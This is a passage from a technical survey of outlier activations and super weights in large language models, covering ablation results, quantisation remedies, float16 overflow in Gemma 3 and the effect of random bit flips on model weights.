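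In larger models that predict the next token, Dettmers and colleagues zeroed all the outlier features, at most seven dimensions, before the attention matrices. Perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, which would take a model from 12.5 to roughly 90–140. That is very bad but far from random output. Removing seven random dimensions raised perplexity by only 0.1%. They also tested each layer separately, passing the intact values to the next layer so that errors could not build up. In this test, the largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average.

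Zeroing random dimensions is an imperfect control for zeroing outlier dimensions, because zero is a normal value only for ordinary dimensions. A model might fail without its outliers because it loses the information they carried about the text, or because later layers never received a zero in those dimensions during training.

### Zeroing and averaging massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues separated these two possibilities. They overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The table shows average accuracy over five multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 40%.

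| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no harm.

Both models need these values, even though the values contain almost no information about the text. In Llama-2-13B, the larger one averages −1,277.5 across 100 passages, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. It works like the reference voltage in a circuit, which carries no signal but is needed to measure one.

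Because a massive activation is a constant, anyone who has stored its average value could restore it without knowing what the prompt was about, although they would need to know which tokens should have one. If the activation did carry information about the text, a stored number couldn't replace it. The model has no such backup, so the third premise still holds, but an engineer could easily add one. The backup wouldn't help against amplification, because the replacement is as large as the original.

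Owen and colleagues extended the test to 17 models with massive activations, replacing those activations with one average for the first token and another for later tokens. This was practically harmless in every model, but the effect of zeroing them on WikiText perplexity varied enormously between models.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
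| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

The remaining three, GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, changed by less than 0.5%, and OPT-6.7B did not get worse. In total, six of the 17 models collapsed, three were badly damaged and eight were hardly affected.

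Differences in perplexity among the collapsed models mean little. A perplexity far above that of uniform guessing over the vocabulary only shows that a model assigns high probability to wrong tokens, and a single correct token given zero probability makes the perplexity infinite. That may be why Llama-2-7B had infinite perplexity in one study and a perplexity of 8,977 in the other, which put the start-of-text marker before each text.

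Neither the number of parameters nor the size of the activations predicts which models fail. Gemma-3-4B was badly damaged, but a smaller and a larger Gemma-3 model were not, although all three have activations too large for a common 16-bit format. Owen and colleagues found only a weak pattern: models tend to collapse if their massive activations rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly. Gemma-7B collapsed without quite fitting this pattern.

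The method may explain part of that pattern. The researchers zeroed the values where they first appeared, but in OPT, Phi-2 and Falcon-2-11B the values build up over several layers, so later layers could have restored much of what the intervention removed. These models may depend on their massive activations as much as Llama does, but have more than one source for them.

In Llama models, the source is very concentrated. Oh and colleagues zeroed five rows of the gate matrix and the matching five rows of the up matrix in a single layer. In the reverse test, they kept those rows and zeroed all the others in both matrices, which removes several thousand times as many weights. The perplexities below are averages over three collections of text.

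| Model | Intact | Five rows zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 | 123 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 |

The dependence does not disappear with size. In the largest model, these rows contain about 0.00004% of the parameters. The intact remainder of the layer's gate and up matrices is of little use without them, whereas the five rows can almost do the layer's job alone, at least by this measure. (Average accuracy in the 70B model still fell from 80% to 59% when only the five rows remained.)

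Gemma-2 models again behave differently. Oh and colleagues could delete all of both matrices in the corresponding layer without a noticeable loss. These models normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the researchers found no attention sinks in them. Phi-3-medium was also robust, unlike the smaller Phi-3-mini. Oh and colleagues suggest that its longer training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, kept it from relying on a few rows.

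### Super weights

The smallest candidate for a single point of failure is a single parameter, called a super weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one such parameter to zero in Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B, raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35%. The perplexity increase is about 210-fold, although the abstract gives it as three orders of magnitude. Zeroing 7,000 other large weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.08.

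Removing the super weight from the model shifts its predictions towards common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9%.

Removing the super weight shrinks the massive activation by 75%, but this appears to cause only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues report that restoring the activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Perplexity improved only to 721, about a tenth of the way back on a logarithmic scale. The 42% may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the restored model's scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31%.

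The super weight acts on every token, so it probably does something useful at ordinary tokens too. Stored averages can replace massive activations, but they can't fully replace the weight that produces them. A copy of the weight can, and few copies would be needed, since Yu and colleagues found no model with more than six super weights. The exact value does not seem critical, since making a super weight somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy.

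Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test in ten models. Earlier work had identified super weights in five of these models from unusually large activations, and zeroing those weights made all five collapse. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. In Mistral-7B, zeroing a single weight made perplexity infinite.

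Perplexity can make the damage look more uniform than it is. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test compares four given answers, and the right one can remain the most likely of the four even when the model would never write any of them.

In the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found in the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices. Perplexity and accuracy stayed practically the same. They conclude that the super weight phenomenon "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

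The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Yu and colleagues had already shown that a super weight need not be the largest weight, so a search by size could easily miss it. Other ablations suggest that the search did miss something important in most of the five models. Two of them, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for small groups of neurons that a model cannot work without, counting a group as critical if zeroing it raised perplexity at least tenfold. A neuron here is usually one output of a $W_{\text{down}}$ matrix. They found critical groups of four neurons in the instruction-following versions of both Llama-3.2 models and a group of 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zeroing just three neurons made a DeepSeek model built from Llama-3.1-8B collapse. Of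 the five models, only Gemma-2-9B may really lack such a component, since zeroing its massive activations also did little damage.

A small critical group is not the same as one critical weight, however. Qin and colleagues tested the groups of four in both Llama-3.2 models piece by piece:

| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | at most 18.5 | at most 13.7 |
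| Any two | at most 19.7 | at most 14.2 |
| Any three | at most 24.9 | at most 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Each neuron has three backups, so no one neuron is a single point of failure, but the group of four is if a fault can affect them all at once. Qin and colleagues saw the same threshold when they asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% without one critical neuron, 46% without two and 0.0005% without three.

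Not every model has such a small group. The group in Qwen2.5-32B had 45 neurons, and zeroing them raised perplexity only to about 100. The largest reported increase, 20 orders of magnitude, was in Gemma-7B. In the 72-billion-parameter model named in the abstract, perplexity rose from 10.2 to about 22,400.

One paper argues that critical neurons are not just outliers, because its results were nearly identical in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. This rules out rounding as the cause of the collapse, but the neurons could still have unusually large values.

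It is therefore still unknown whether the Llama-3.2 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B have super weights in the strict sense. A search by size cannot answer this question, and Qin and colleagues zeroed neurons rather than individual weights.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many newer models, such as Mixtral-8x7B, are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of a layer's feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small number of experts that are pivotal to such models. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for individual super weights instead, using activation spikes to pick the candidates. All four models in this test had such spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidates. Zeroing three weights was enough, and these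 weights belong to the same three experts that the earlier work had identified.

In mixture-of-experts models, routers are trained to spread tokens across experts, which may prevent any one weight from becoming essential. Qwen3-MoE balances the load over a larger batch of text than the others, so its experts can specialise more. Wesel suggests this may explain the exception but did not test it.

The other three models may also have super weights that the search missed. Large spikes remained after Wesel removed every candidate, so they probably had another source. As with the five models of Subramanian and colleagues, failing to find a critical weight is weaker evidence than finding one.

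### Compensation after retraining

The third premise depends on how much time the model has to adapt. Without further training, most of the collapsed models have nothing to replace what they lost, but a little training can change that. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT-base's two outlier dimensions before fine-tuning instead of after, the drop in its MNLI score shrank from 27.9 points to 1.4, and no test score fell by more than three points.

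*Superweight Surgery* reports a similar recovery in OLMo-1B. After a super weight was deleted, a small trained patch to one row of weights restored about 93% of the lost performance. The patch compensated for the missing weight in a different, more distributed way rather than recreating it.

Training can also reduce the dependence in advance. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B while randomly switching off its massive weights, often at first and less often as training went on. When they later zeroed the three most important rows of each matrix, average accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fell from 76.1% to 40.3%. The result depended on the fine-tuning method, however, and the protected model still dropped to 47.7% with another common method.

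A single fault can therefore make a model collapse, even though a nearby set of weights would do the same job without that weakness. This makes repair look promising, but it doesn't help a user whose model fails halfway through an answer.

### Coordinates and directions

All of these ablations act on particular coordinates, which a rotation of the residual stream would change without changing the function. To see why, let each row of $X$ be the hidden state of one token and $W$ a matrix that reads it. If $Q$ is a rotation, its transpose $Q^\top$ reverses it, so $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix and

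$$XW = X(QQ^\top)W = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The rotated copy stores $Q^\top W$ instead of $W$, and its hidden states are $XQ$ instead of $X$.

Take a hidden state with two dimensions, $x = (100,\ 1)$, and a matrix with a single column, $W = (0.5,\ 2)^\top$. The output is $100 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 2 = 52$. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad xQ \approx (71.4,\ -70.0), \qquad Q^\top W \approx (1.77,\ 1.06)^\top$$

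The hidden state no longer has one coordinate that stands out, but the output is still $126.25 - 74.25 = 52$. The direction of the old first coordinate is now $(0.71,\ -0.71)$, so we can remove either a coordinate or that direction and compare the results.

| What is removed | Output in the original coordinates | Output in the rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 52 |
| First coordinate | 2 | −74.25 |
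| Second coordinate | 50 | 126.25 |
| The direction of the outlier | 2 | 2 |

Removing the outlier's direction does the same damage in both versions, because they compute the same function and depend on that direction equally. The damage from removing a single coordinate differs between them, and whether rotation helps depends on the number of dimensions. With only two dimensions, rotation increases the damage, because each new coordinate holds about 70% of the outlier and both become critical. With 4,096 dimensions, a well-chosen rotation leaves only about 41 of the outlier's 2,622 in each coordinate, so losing one matters much less.

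The same arithmetic applies to amplification. An error of 0.01 in the one weight that multiplies the outlier changes the output by 26, but after rotation an error of that size in any single weight changes it by only about 0.4. If all 4,096 weights have independent errors of this size, the total is typically $\sqrt{4096} \times 0.41 \approx 26$ again. Rotation by itself therefore protects against a large error in one weight but not against equally large errors in all of them, though engineers also use it to make rounding errors smaller.

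Corrupting a weight, overwriting a normalisation gain or deleting a dimension damages a stored coordinate, so the harm depends on the basis in which the model's weights are stored. The importance of the super weight in Llama-7B probably depends on the basis in this way, because rotating the residual stream would spread its contribution over thousands of weights.

Other failures depend on a direction rather than a single coordinate. A prompt that prevents the massive activations from forming also does so in the rotated model, because both models give the same output for every prompt. Removing the direction is equally harmful in any coordinate system. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* found that a particular direction in each layer predicts where the length of a token's hidden state increases sharply.

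The intermediate units of the feed-forward block are an exception. The gate multiplies two vectors position by position, so rotating those vectors would change the result. Rotating the residual stream changes the numbers in the rows of the gate and up matrices, but each pair of rows still feeds the same unit as before. Zeroing the five pairs that Oh and colleagues identified in Llama-3-70B would therefore do the same damage in a rotated copy of the model.

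## Rounding and overflow

Outliers can ruin a model's output even if nobody attacks or edits the model, because computers store numbers with limited precision and range. If a low-precision format has to cover one very large value, it has few distinct values left to represent the small ones. If the value is too large for the format, the computer stores infinity instead.

Engineers take these risks because low precision saves a lot of memory and computing time. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 175 billion parameters needs at least 350 GB of memory. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8-bit integers can halve the memory and nearly double the speed of matrix multiplication. Rounding only the weights saves memory, and most weights can be rounded with little error. The gain in speed also requires rounding the activations to integers, including the outliers.

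### One scale for all tokens or one for each

The example below has three tokens and three dimensions. One token has a massive activation of 2,622, and another has an outlier feature at −40. With a single 8-bit scale, the 2,622 makes the step between neighbouring values about 20.6.

| Token | True values | After rounding, one scale for all | After rounding, one scale per token |
|---|---|---|---|
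| Spike token | 2,622; 0.2; −0.6 | 2,622; 0; 0 | 2,622; 0; 0 |
| Ordinary token | 0.9; 0.2; −1.1 | 0; 0; 0 | 0.901; 0.199; −1.1 |
| Token with an outlier feature | −40; 0.2; −1.1 | −41.3; 0; 0 | −40; 0.315; −0.945 |

With a separate scale for each token, a spike token no longer makes ordinary tokens lose their small values. The spike token still loses its own, but a text of 4,096 tokens may contain only two such tokens.

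Giving each token its own scale doesn't help with outlier features, because they are large for most tokens. In the larger models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, about three quarters of tokens are affected, and each of these still gets a coarse scale. With a step of 0.315, values between −3.5 and 3.5 are rounded to only 23 of the 255 available integers. In 4-bit arithmetic, where the integers run from −7 to 7, the step would be 5.7, and everything between about −2.9 and 2.9 would become zero.

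A separate scale for each dimension would solve the problem, but it doesn't suit the hardware. If $t_i$ is the scale of token $i$, $c_j$ the scale of weight column $j$, and hats mark integers, then

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik}W_{kj} \approx t_i\,c_j \sum_k \hat X_{ik}\hat W_{kj}$$

The chip can add up the integer products quickly and apply both scales once at the end. With a separate scale for each dimension $k$, it would have to scale each product before adding it, which would slow down every step.

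Xiao, Lin and colleagues simulated all three schemes in OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters. On four tests where guessing would average about 31%, the model averaged 69.5% at 16 bits. At 8 bits, it averaged 33.1% with one scale for all tokens, 32.9% with one scale per token and 69.4% with one scale per dimension.

### What normalisation changes

The example exaggerates the danger of massive activations, because most matrices never receive a value of 2,622. Quantised models usually keep the residual stream at 16 bits or more and round only the inputs to matrix multiplications. Most of these inputs have just been normalised, which reduces the 2,622 to about 55 if the gains are 1, while a typical entry for an ordinary token is around 1. Even with one scale for all tokens, the rounding step at 8 bits is then about 0.43, which is coarse but far from ruinous. At 4 bits the step would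 be about 7.9, and almost all ordinary entries would round to zero.

Outlier features persist after normalisation. Dettmers and colleagues measured them mostly in inputs that had already been normalised, so the matrices receive values like −40.

Normalisation also does not limit the input to $W_{\text{down}}$. In *PrefixQuant*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found input values above 1,500 in the second layer of Llama-2-7B. When they rounded activations to 4 bits with a separate scale for each token, two of 2,048 tokens caused 94.7% of the squared error in the layer's output. Those errors can reach other tokens because spike tokens receive much of the attention.

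### Mixed precision

LLM.int8(), the method of Dettmers and colleagues, keeps any dimension with a value above 6.0 at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8. It multiplies the two parts separately and adds the results:

$$Y = \sum_{k\in O} X_k W_k + S \odot \sum_{k\notin O} \hat X_k \hat W_k$$

Here $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions, $X_k$ is column $k$ of the activations, $W_k$ is row $k$ of the weights, and $S$ holds the products of the scales. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, $O$ contains at most seven dimensions, so the method needs only about 0.1% more memory than 8-bit storage alone. The table gives perplexities for some of Meta's models.

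| Arithmetic | 125M | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token and weight column | 35.84 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with the range shifted to fit the values | 25.72 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain 8-bit rounding, the 13B model does worse than the 6.7B model. Shifting the range recovers much of the loss because most outlier dimensions keep one sign, which leaves nearly half the integers in a symmetric range unused. LLM.int8() recovers all of the loss. Rounding with a single scale damages the smallest model most, even though it has just one outlier feature, so outlier features can't be the only cause of the damage.

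The drawback of mixed precision is that it can slow a model down. Xiao, Lin and colleagues measured that OPT-13B took 153 milliseconds to process four 256-token texts at 16 bits and 237 milliseconds with LLM.int8(). But Dettmers and colleagues, who developed LLM.int8(), report that it roughly doubles the speed of multiplications as large as those in a 175-billion-parameter model.

### Moving the scale into the weights

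SmoothQuant divides each activation dimension by a constant $s_j$ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged. The constant depends on the largest activation and the largest weight in that dimension:

$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose that ordinary dimensions reach 3.5, an outlier dimension reaches 40, and all weights reach 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the outlier dimension gets a constant of 20 and the others get about 5.9. After scaling, the largest activations are 2.0 in the outlier dimension and 0.59 in the others, and the largest weights are the same. The 11-fold gap in the activations becomes a 3.4-fold gap in both activations and weights, which 8 bits can handle. Engineers can fold the division into the preceding normalisation gains, so it usually adds no computation when the model runs.

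On OPT-175B, plain 8-bit rounding lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 66.9% to 35.5%. SmoothQuant scored 66.8% with a single fixed scale per matrix, and LLM.int8() scored 66.7%. SmoothQuant also ran up to 1.56 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

At 4 bits, scaling can no longer balance outliers between activations and weights. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) reports a perplexity of 83.12 for Llama-2-7B quantized to 4 bits with SmoothQuant, compared with 5.47 for the unquantized model. *DFRot* (2024) points out that scaling only moves outliers from the activations to the weights, and that no good balance between the two exists when the outliers are very large.

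### Rotation

In QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues use the rotation described earlier, which spreads an outlier over many dimensions without changing the model's function. They build most of it into the weights in advance, but they rotate the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ while the model runs, because a rotation can't be moved through the gate's elementwise multiplication. $W_{\text{down}}$ contains the inverse rotation. The method uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so they spread a single large value evenly. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix takes about $d\log_2 d$ operations instead of $d^2$.

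With weights, activations and stored attention keys and values all at 4 bits, QuaRot achieved a perplexity of 6.10 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 83.12 for SmoothQuant. The comparison is somewhat unfair because QuaRot also used GPTQ, a more careful way of rounding weights. With plain rounding, QuaRot's perplexity was 8.37, still about a tenth of SmoothQuant's. At 8 bits, its perplexity with plain rounding was 5.50, almost the same as the unquantized model's. Larger models lost less at 4 bits, with the average accuracy of Llama-2-70B falling from 77.1% to 76.0%.

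Rotation leaves a spike token much larger than its neighbours because it mixes the dimensions of each token separately and preserves the length of the vector. A value of 1,500 spread over the 11,008 units of Llama-2-7B's intermediate vector becomes about 14 in every unit. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured a maximum of nearly 15 after rotation, still hundreds of times larger than the values for normal tokens. The squared error in the second layer's output fell from 54.63 to 7.88.

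### Prefixes that hold the spikes

In PrefixQuant, Chen, Liu and colleagues put one to four tokens that readily carry massive activations, such as a full stop or the start-of-text marker, in front of every prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the prefix is only the start-of-text marker. The full-precision model computes the prefix's keys and values once, and the quantised model reuses them. Since the prefix already contains the spike tokens, the prompt no longer produces any, and the squared error in the earlier example falls to 0.04.

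The researchers added the remedies to Llama-3-8B one at a time, keeping weights and stored keys and values at 4 bits throughout. The intact model has a perplexity of 6.14.

| Remedies so far | 4-bit activations | 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 1,282 | 12.66 |
| Plus rotation | 24.98 | 10.88 |
| Plus a search for better ranges | 11.70 | 9.08 |
| Plus prefix | 7.53 | 6.81 |
| Plus brief training to compensate for errors | 7.23 | 6.59 |

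The table shows that rotation and prefixes solve different parts of the problem, but it doesn't rank the remedies, because each gain depends on the steps before it.

A prefix helps most when the scale is fixed in advance. Fixing the scale makes the model faster, but the same scale must then fit every token. With fixed scales and 4-bit activations, the prefix lowered perplexity from 141 to 7.93. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports a similar benefit at 8 bits, where its prefix raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by more than 30 percentage points over the best earlier method with fixed scales.

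### Low-bit inference in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, 8-bit arithmetic in open models caused almost no loss of accuracy, and 4-bit arithmetic was usable with some loss. The January 2025 version of *PrefixQuant* reports that average accuracy on five commonsense tests falls at 4 bits from 72.7% to 71.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 80.0% to 77.1% for Llama-3-70B. A 4-bit Llama-2-7B processes prompts 2.7 times as fast as the 16-bit version and generates text 2.2 times as fast.

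Losses are larger on harder tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy drops from 62.1% to 56.0% with PrefixQuant and to 34.3% with QuaRot, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Raising the activations to 8 bits improves QuaRot's score only to 38.4%, so outlier activations are probably not the main reason it is low. The 4-bit weights or stored keys and values may be responsible.

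Newer methods such as SpinQuant and OSTQuant (2025) train the rotation instead of choosing it at random. Many users avoid the activation problem by rounding only the weights and computing at 16 bits, which saves memory but gives up the faster integer multiplication.

Researchers have also begun to remove the cause during training. In their 2026 survey, Su and colleagues still describe extreme tokens as an obstacle to low-precision use, but report that gated attention reduces the loss from quantisation. This may make prefixes unnecessary in future models. Rotation may remain useful for longer, since GPT-OSS has no massive activations but still has dimensions that are large for most tokens, which per-token scaling can't handle.

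### Overflow in Gemma 3

Overflow occurs when a number is too large for its format, and it can happen in 16-bit formats too, of which the two common ones are float16 and bfloat16. Float16 uses five bits for the exponent and ten for the fraction, so its largest number is 65,504. Bfloat16 uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction, so it can represent numbers up to about $10^{38}$, but less precisely. Near 60,000, neighbouring numbers are 32 apart in float16 and 256 apart in bfloat16.

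In March 2025, shortly after Google released Gemma 3, the fine-tuning software company Unsloth found that the model's activations and gradients became infinite in float16. Its *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025) reports values above 65,504, the largest finite number in float16, in the models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The problem affected older Nvidia cards, such as the T4 and V100, whose fast matrix units support float16 but not bfloat16.

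One infinite value can invalidate the whole output. It makes the root mean square in RMSNorm infinite, so the finite entries become zero and the infinite entry becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is stored as "not a number" (NaN). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the next matrix multiplication spreads it to every dimension. If this happens at the first token, attention spreads it to all the other tokens.

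Dettmers and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that outliers could make 16-bit training unstable in this way. Even Llama-2-7B would overflow if it computed RMSNorm entirely in float16, because the square of any number of 256 or more exceeds the float16 limit. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore compute RMSNorm in 32 bits, even in a model that otherwise multiplies 4-bit integers. In Gemma 3, the activations exceed the float16 limit even before squaring.

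Owen and colleagues link the overflow to successive normalisation steps, citing an analysis by Daniel Han of Unsloth. Gemma 3 normalises the input to each block and then normalises the output before adding it to the residual stream. The second step can produce very large values, and the peaks in several Gemma models rise from layer to layer. But an extra normalisation after each block greatly lowered the peak in the 7B training runs of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, so this design doesn't always lead to large activations. Normalisation limits the size of each entry before the learned gains scale it, so Gemma's gains probably matter as much as where the normalisation is placed.

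Unsloth's fix keeps intermediate activations in bfloat16, which has enough range, and does the matrix multiplications in float16, which the older cards can do quickly. The remaining operations, including normalisation, run in 32-bit arithmetic. Running everything at 32 bits would be simpler, and Owen and colleagues did so for their Gemma 3 experiments, but Unsloth says this makes matrix multiplication four to ten times slower in some cases. According to Unsloth's *Gemma 3* (2025), full fine-tuning still defaults to 32 bits on cards without bfloat16.

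### Rounding as evidence of a single point of failure

Rounding activations can reduce OPT-66B to guessing because of a handful of outlier dimensions, but this is weaker evidence that those dimensions are a single point of failure than it appears. The outlier sets the rounding scale, so rounding preserves it and erases many of the ordinary values, whereas ablation removes the outlier and leaves the ordinary values alone. A model could therefore fail under rounding even if it made no use of the outlier.

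Dettmers and colleagues argue that the outliers themselves also need high precision, because even tiny errors in them greatly reduce accuracy. LLM.int8() is a poor test of this claim, because it both stores the outliers more precisely and gives the other dimensions a finer scale. SmoothQuant is a better test, because it rounds the outliers to 8 bits along with everything else. With it, OPT-175B loses only 0.1 points of accuracy, so the coarse shared scale seems to cause most of the accuracy loss.

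The failure also depends on the arithmetic and the model. OPT-66B works at 8 bits if each dimension has its own scale, and BLOOM-176B, which is about the same size as OPT-175B, lost only four points with plain rounding. Quantisation error from outliers is usually a known engineering problem, because engineers can measure the damage before they release a quantised model. The fifth premise, that nobody catches the damage in time, is therefore usually false, though sabotaged weights that misbehave only after rounding are an exception.

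Fixed scales leave a smaller risk because engineers set them from sample texts, while the positions of spike tokens after the first vary from prompt to prompt. SmoothQuant with fixed scales lowered BLOOM-176B's score by 0.8 points, which Xiao, Lin and colleagues attribute to differences between the sample texts and the test texts. An average over a test set could hide a much larger error on a rare prompt.

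Overflow is closer than rounding to a true single point of failure, because one number above the limit can make the whole output invalid, even if the model barely depends on that number. For example, Gemma-3-1B works almost as well with its massive activations set to zero, yet those activations can overflow in float16. Zeroing them is not a general fix, because it badly damages Gemma-3-4B. Overflow is easy to detect, since software can check for infinities and NaNs after every layer.

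## Corrupted and sabotaged weights

Unlike rounding, which slightly changes almost every weight, a memory fault or an attacker can make a large change to a single weight. The damage depends heavily on the activation that the weight multiplies.

### How an outlier amplifies an error

An error in a weight shifts the output by the error times the activation that the weight multiplies, so an outlier activation amplifies it. The same fault can therefore be harmless in one row of a matrix and ruinous in another. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) use this relation to explain why one flipped bit can wreck a language model, and they call such a bit a single point of failure.

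How much one bit flip changes a weight depends on the number format. One flip changes an 8-bit integer by at most 128. If the largest weight in a group sets the scale, the worst flip changes a weight by about the size of that largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.1, the worst flip shifts the output by about 0.1 when the input is 1, and by about 14 when the input is 141, the highest value Liu and Chen report.

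A bit flip can change a floating-point weight far more than an 8-bit integer weight. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives an example in which one flip turns a float16 weight of 0.5 into 32,768. An error that large can be ruinous without involving an outlier, so experiments on 8-bit weights are more informative about the role of outliers.

This relation covers only one matrix multiplication, and the rest of the network can absorb or amplify the error. For example, a very large wrong value acts like a new outlier because normalisation then shrinks everything else in that token's hidden state. The effect also depends on how many tokens are involved. An outlier feature is large for many tokens, so a fault in a weight that multiplies it disturbs all of them directly. A massive activation amplifies the fault at only one or two tokens, but those tokens receive so much attention that the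 error may spread to others.

### Random flips

Cosmic radiation and low chip voltage can accidentally flip bits. Liu and Chen stored the weights of several models as 8-bit integers and randomly flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0003. They first tested OPT-125M, a small Meta model with a perplexity of about 25. Most of the 500 trials barely changed its perplexity, but in 26 trials it passed 100, their threshold for failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

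They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four other models:

| Model | Average flips per trial | Failed trials | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The two largest models received almost the same number of bit flips, but Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times and Llama-2-7B once. In nearly every trial, both kept working with more than 15 million wrong bits. Almost all bits seem harmless to flip, and models seem to differ in how many dangerous ones they have.

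If a single fatal bit caused each failure in Qwen2.5-7B, the 3.4% failure rate implies roughly 115 fatal bits among the 52 billion that could flip. A random flip would then have about a one in 450 million chance of hitting a fatal bit. A server with one uncorrected flip in its weights every day would run for more than a million years, on average, before the model collapsed. This rough count of fatal bits may be too high, because the millions of other errors in each trial could have made the model more fragile.

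The 3.4% comes from a stress test, so it is not the risk that an ordinary user faces. Liu and Chen did not measure how often memory flips bits in normal use, but flips would have to be extraordinarily frequent for this kind of collapse to be common on any one machine. The error correction available on many GPUs also repairs isolated flips. An occasional collapse is more plausible across a very large fleet without error correction.

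### Three traced failures

Liu and Chen traced some of the failures to individual bits. In each of three models, they verified that flipping one such bit alone made the model fail. The table also shows the largest input that the corrupted weight multiplies, and how that input's dimension ranks among all the matrix's input dimensions.

| Model | Intact perplexity | After one flip | Largest input | Rank of the dimension |
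|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2 of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1 of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141 | 1 of 3,584 |

All three dimensions are in the top 0.3% of their layer. If the corrupted weights had nothing to do with outliers, the chance of three ranks this high would be less than one in five billion, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Selection might explain the pattern, because there are only three cases and Liu and Chen traced only trials they considered representative. Most of the 34 failures in Qwen2.5-7B could still have other causes.

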